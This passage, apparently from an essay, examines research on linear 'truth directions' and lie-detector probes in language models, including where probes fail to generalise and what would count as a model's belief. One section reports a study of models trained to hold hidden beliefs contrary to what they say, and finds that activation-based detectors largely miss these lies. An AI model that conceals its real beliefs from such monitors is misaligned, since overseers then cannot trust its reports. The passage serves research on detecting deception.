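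The formula with two directions can describe all of this if the length of **t**_P changes from layer to layer. If **t**_G has length 1 and is at right angles to **t**_P, the reading along **t**_G + **t**_P is 1 plus the squared length of **t**_P for a true affirmative statement, and 1 minus it for a true negated one:

| Length of **t**_P | True, affirmative | True, negated | Result for negated statements |
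|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −3 | Backwards |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | No better than guessing |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | Correct |

These lengths are invented, but the first row is close to what Poulis and colleagues measured at layer 7, where **t**_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and **t**_G for about 10%, a ratio of nearly four to one. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues chose, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, **t**_G accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions belongs to a transitional stage in the computation and isn't a general fact about how models represent truth.

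The revised rule has to mention the layer, but it is still stated in terms of features, because every feature belongs to a layer. The weights between the layers would explain why the second direction fades, but a rule about which direction to read at which layer can be exact without that explanation.

Other exceptions are harder to repair. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". They scored each probe by the chance that it gives a random true statement a higher reading than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. So there is a direction that separates true from false statements about the longer lists fairly well, but it differs from the one that works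 for the shorter lists. The results for arithmetic were similar, and they suggest that the number of steps matters more than the subject. A probe trained on sums with one operation scored 0.96 on statements about cities, yet probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

The truth direction also depended on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact produced a direction almost at right angles to the one found without the question. Different wordings of the question led to similar directions, so the single condition "if the prompt asks for a judgement" might cover many prompts. But if every kind of counting or calculation needs its own direction, the rule about truth will become a list, like the list of words that a "starts with S" feature misses.

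These experiments are limited because the harder statements were also longer, the models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the probes read only the last token. The models might represent truth at other tokens, or in a form that no single direction captures.

Other recent work also found that probes carry over unevenly. In 2025 Yuntai Bao and colleagues found that truth directions carried over well between logical variants of a statement but less well to general-knowledge quizzes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, from the same year, tested probes on altered versions of familiar statements and attributed the probes' success to superficial resemblance. In 2026 Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues proposed that some truth directions are general and others narrow, with boundaries between empirical, logical and fictional truth.

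### Why a model would have a truth direction

Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a truth direction could still arise. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, a model that can tell whether the text so far is true will predict the rest better. A one-layer model trained on artificial data of this kind first memorised individual facts. Its activations began to separate true statements from false ones along a line only after much longer training.

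This gives some reason to expect the direction to work on facts that researchers haven't tested, because the same training pressure applies to all of them. It also suggests that the direction might fail when the model writes as somebody who is wrong about the world. A model predicts text better if it tracks whether the author gets things right, which in that case differs from tracking whether a particular sentence is true.

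von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this case. Bürger was one of the researchers. They had three models play characters such as conspiracy theorists, whose beliefs contradict the facts, and collected 8,916 answers, which people then checked. Many of the eight probes they tried failed to flag the false answers reliably, especially when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. In an easier test, where only the characters give false answers, a probe could succeed just by detecting that the model is playing a character.

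It isn't obvious which vocabulary would describe this exception. Under the three-way test for exceptions, the cause could be another feature, something in the weights or geometry, or a fact about the situation that no short list of features captures. von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth doesn't correlate with other concepts, which would help if the method is at fault. Researchers might also be looking for the wrong property, since the model may have one direction for "true" and another for "true according to the character".

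There is a precedent in a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that probes could read the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of only 1.7%. But Friedman and Duede point out that the results are very different if researchers describe the board in terms of whose turn it is instead of black and white. They see this as a warning that researchers may find their own concepts in a model. It also means that a failed probe is weak evidence against features, because a probe for a better-chosen property might succeed.

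### Four conditions for belief

So far the question has been whether a reading matches the truth, but many researchers want to know whether the model *believes* a statement. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief.

| Condition | What it requires | How the truth directions do |
|---|---|---|
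| Accuracy | Readings are mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer | Well on simple facts |
| Coherence | Readings are consistent, survive rewording and extend to combinations of statements | Well for "not", "and", "or" and translations |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works across subjects | Poorly for counting and longer calculations |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Well when the model labels statements as true or false, but researchers have tested little else |

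To test whether a model uses its representation of truth, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should stop recommending the umbrella. This test is more demanding than changing a label from TRUE to FALSE, because the belief has to combine with a goal.

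No condition is enough by itself. A direction that tracks whether most Westerners believe a statement would match the truth on almost any list of settled facts, so it could pass a test of accuracy. A direction that tracks what is true in some imaginary world could pass a test of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein link accuracy and coherence to Davidson's idea that an interpreter has to find a speaker mostly right and mostly consistent. Their conditions therefore make his standards of rationality part of what the label "belief" means, though not part of the direction itself.

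Uniformity is the condition most relevant to refinement. If a direction points towards truth for one subject and towards falsehood for another, Herrmann and Levinstein count these as two different ways of reading the model. But they allow that a better theory could restore uniformity, for example by predicting which layer to read for each kind of sentence. The formula with two directions does something similar for negation. But a table with a separate entry for every subject shouldn't count as restoring uniformity, for the same reason that a long list of exceptions isn't much of a refinement.

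Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world but inconclusive evidence about whether they have stable dispositions to act. A more accurate probe wouldn't settle whether they have such dispositions, because it wouldn't show what a model does with the information.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to have a hidden belief that contradicts what they say. He verified the beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning and checking that the beliefs affected other tasks. When a prompt led ordinary models to lie, all four of his detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the written reasoning was right 82% of the time, averaged over lies and honest answers, but Cooney notes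 that his way of verifying beliefs favoured it. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Believing and accepting

A state could meet all four conditions and still be acceptance rather than belief, like the lawyer's attitude to her client's innocence during a trial. Beliefs should change with the evidence, while acceptances should change with the practical stakes and the setting.

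A probe learns whatever distinction its training labels mark, usually "true" versus "false". Friedman and Duede think that just designing data to separate believing from accepting would be a research project.

Someone who thinks findings about features are homonomic can reply that the model may also have features for stakes and evidence. A model that treats a claim differently in court and at home must have picked up the difference from the text, so its activations must carry that information. The rule could then be that a high truth reading counts as belief unless the features for practical stakes are keeping it high.

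An experiment could decide whether this works. Researchers would invent a few hundred claims that the model can't already know, such as "The bridge at Larkdale can carry a ten-tonne lorry". They would change the text around each claim, record the truth reading and ask the model whether to send the lorry across. Belief and acceptance lead to different predictions:

| Change to the text | If the reading tracks belief | If it tracks acceptance |
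|---|---|---|
| A reliable inspector reports that the bridge is weaker | Large fall | Little change, if the practical reasons for accepting the claim remain |
| A mistake would now cost lives, not money | Little change | Large fall |
| The planning exercise that assumed the claim is over | Little change | Large fall |

Stefan Schouten and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding a premise before a statement can shift the statement's truth reading. That result is relevant to the first row, but people can suppose a premise without believing it, so the experiment should compare a premise from a reliable inspector with one from a known liar. Only the inspector's premise should have much effect on a belief.

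In the second stage, researchers would look for features that predict these changes in some settings, such as courtrooms and building sites, and test them in others, such as hospitals and games. Suppose four features predicted 85% of the changes in the new settings, and switching off the ones for stakes made the reading stop responding to stakes. Researchers could then describe the difference between believing and accepting in terms of a few features. Suppose instead that researchers needed new features for each setting, while people who knew only the ordinary meaning of "accepting something for practical purposes" could predict what the model would do in all of them. The precise rule would then have to include the psychological term.

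The third row is less decisive than the other two, because some philosophers think people's beliefs are fragmented and vary with context. Friedman and Duede could also point out that the experiment depends on behaviour throughout, since researchers have to vary the situation and watch what the model does before they know which features to look for. That would support their view of how to investigate a model, but the resulting rule could still be about features.

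### Carrying a finding to another model

Bürger and colleagues found the same two-part pattern in five other models, including versions of Gemma and Mistral, and called it universal. The directions can't transfer between models, because each model's activation space has its own axes. Only the pattern can transfer, and two models can share it in more than one way.

One proposal distinguishes five ways in which components of two models can match. They match *functionally* if they do the same job, *developmentally* if they appear at a similar point in training, and *positionally* if they are in a similar place, such as a third of the way through the layers. They match *relationally* if they interact with other components in the same way, and *configurationally* if they correspond to similar structures in the weights.

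Two models can match in one respect without matching in others. The same proposal came with a study of attention heads that attend to the previous token, in small Pythia models of four sizes trained from different random starts. These heads developed in very similar ways across the models, but their positions were less consistent. In larger models, they appeared earlier in training and developed faster.

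Most of the evidence for truth directions is functional, in that a probe can separate true from false statements in each model. That evidence doesn't justify reading the same relative layer in a new model. A wrong guess about the layer could matter a great deal, because Poulis and colleagues found that a probe that works can be only a few layers away from one that gets negated statements backwards.

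Joshi and colleagues say that before claiming a finding generalises, a researcher should also specify an *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer the question. It could be an association, such as how well a direction separates true statements from false ones, or the effect of an intervention, such as how much the output changes when researchers add the direction. It could also be a counterfactual, such as whether a model would have told the truth on one particular occasion had its activation been different, which needs stronger evidence than the other two. A researcher who has measured only the association in a new model hasn't shown that the intervention effect or the counterfactual carries over.

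Researchers also need to know which hypotheses their evidence can't distinguish. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Simple, uncontroversial facts likewise can't separate "true" from "commonly believed", as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge about their own data. A probe's success on such facts, even in ten models, therefore doesn't show which of the two it detects. Testing the probe on popular misconceptions that the model can identify as false could show which.

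Finally, researchers have to identify which differences between the old case and the new one could change the result. For truth directions, results within a single model have changed with the layer, the number of steps needed to check a statement, whether the prompt asks for a judgement, and whether the model is playing a character. If a direction found with short lists of cities fails on longer lists in Llama, there is little reason to expect one found the same way in Gemma to work on longer lists, even if both work well on simple facts.
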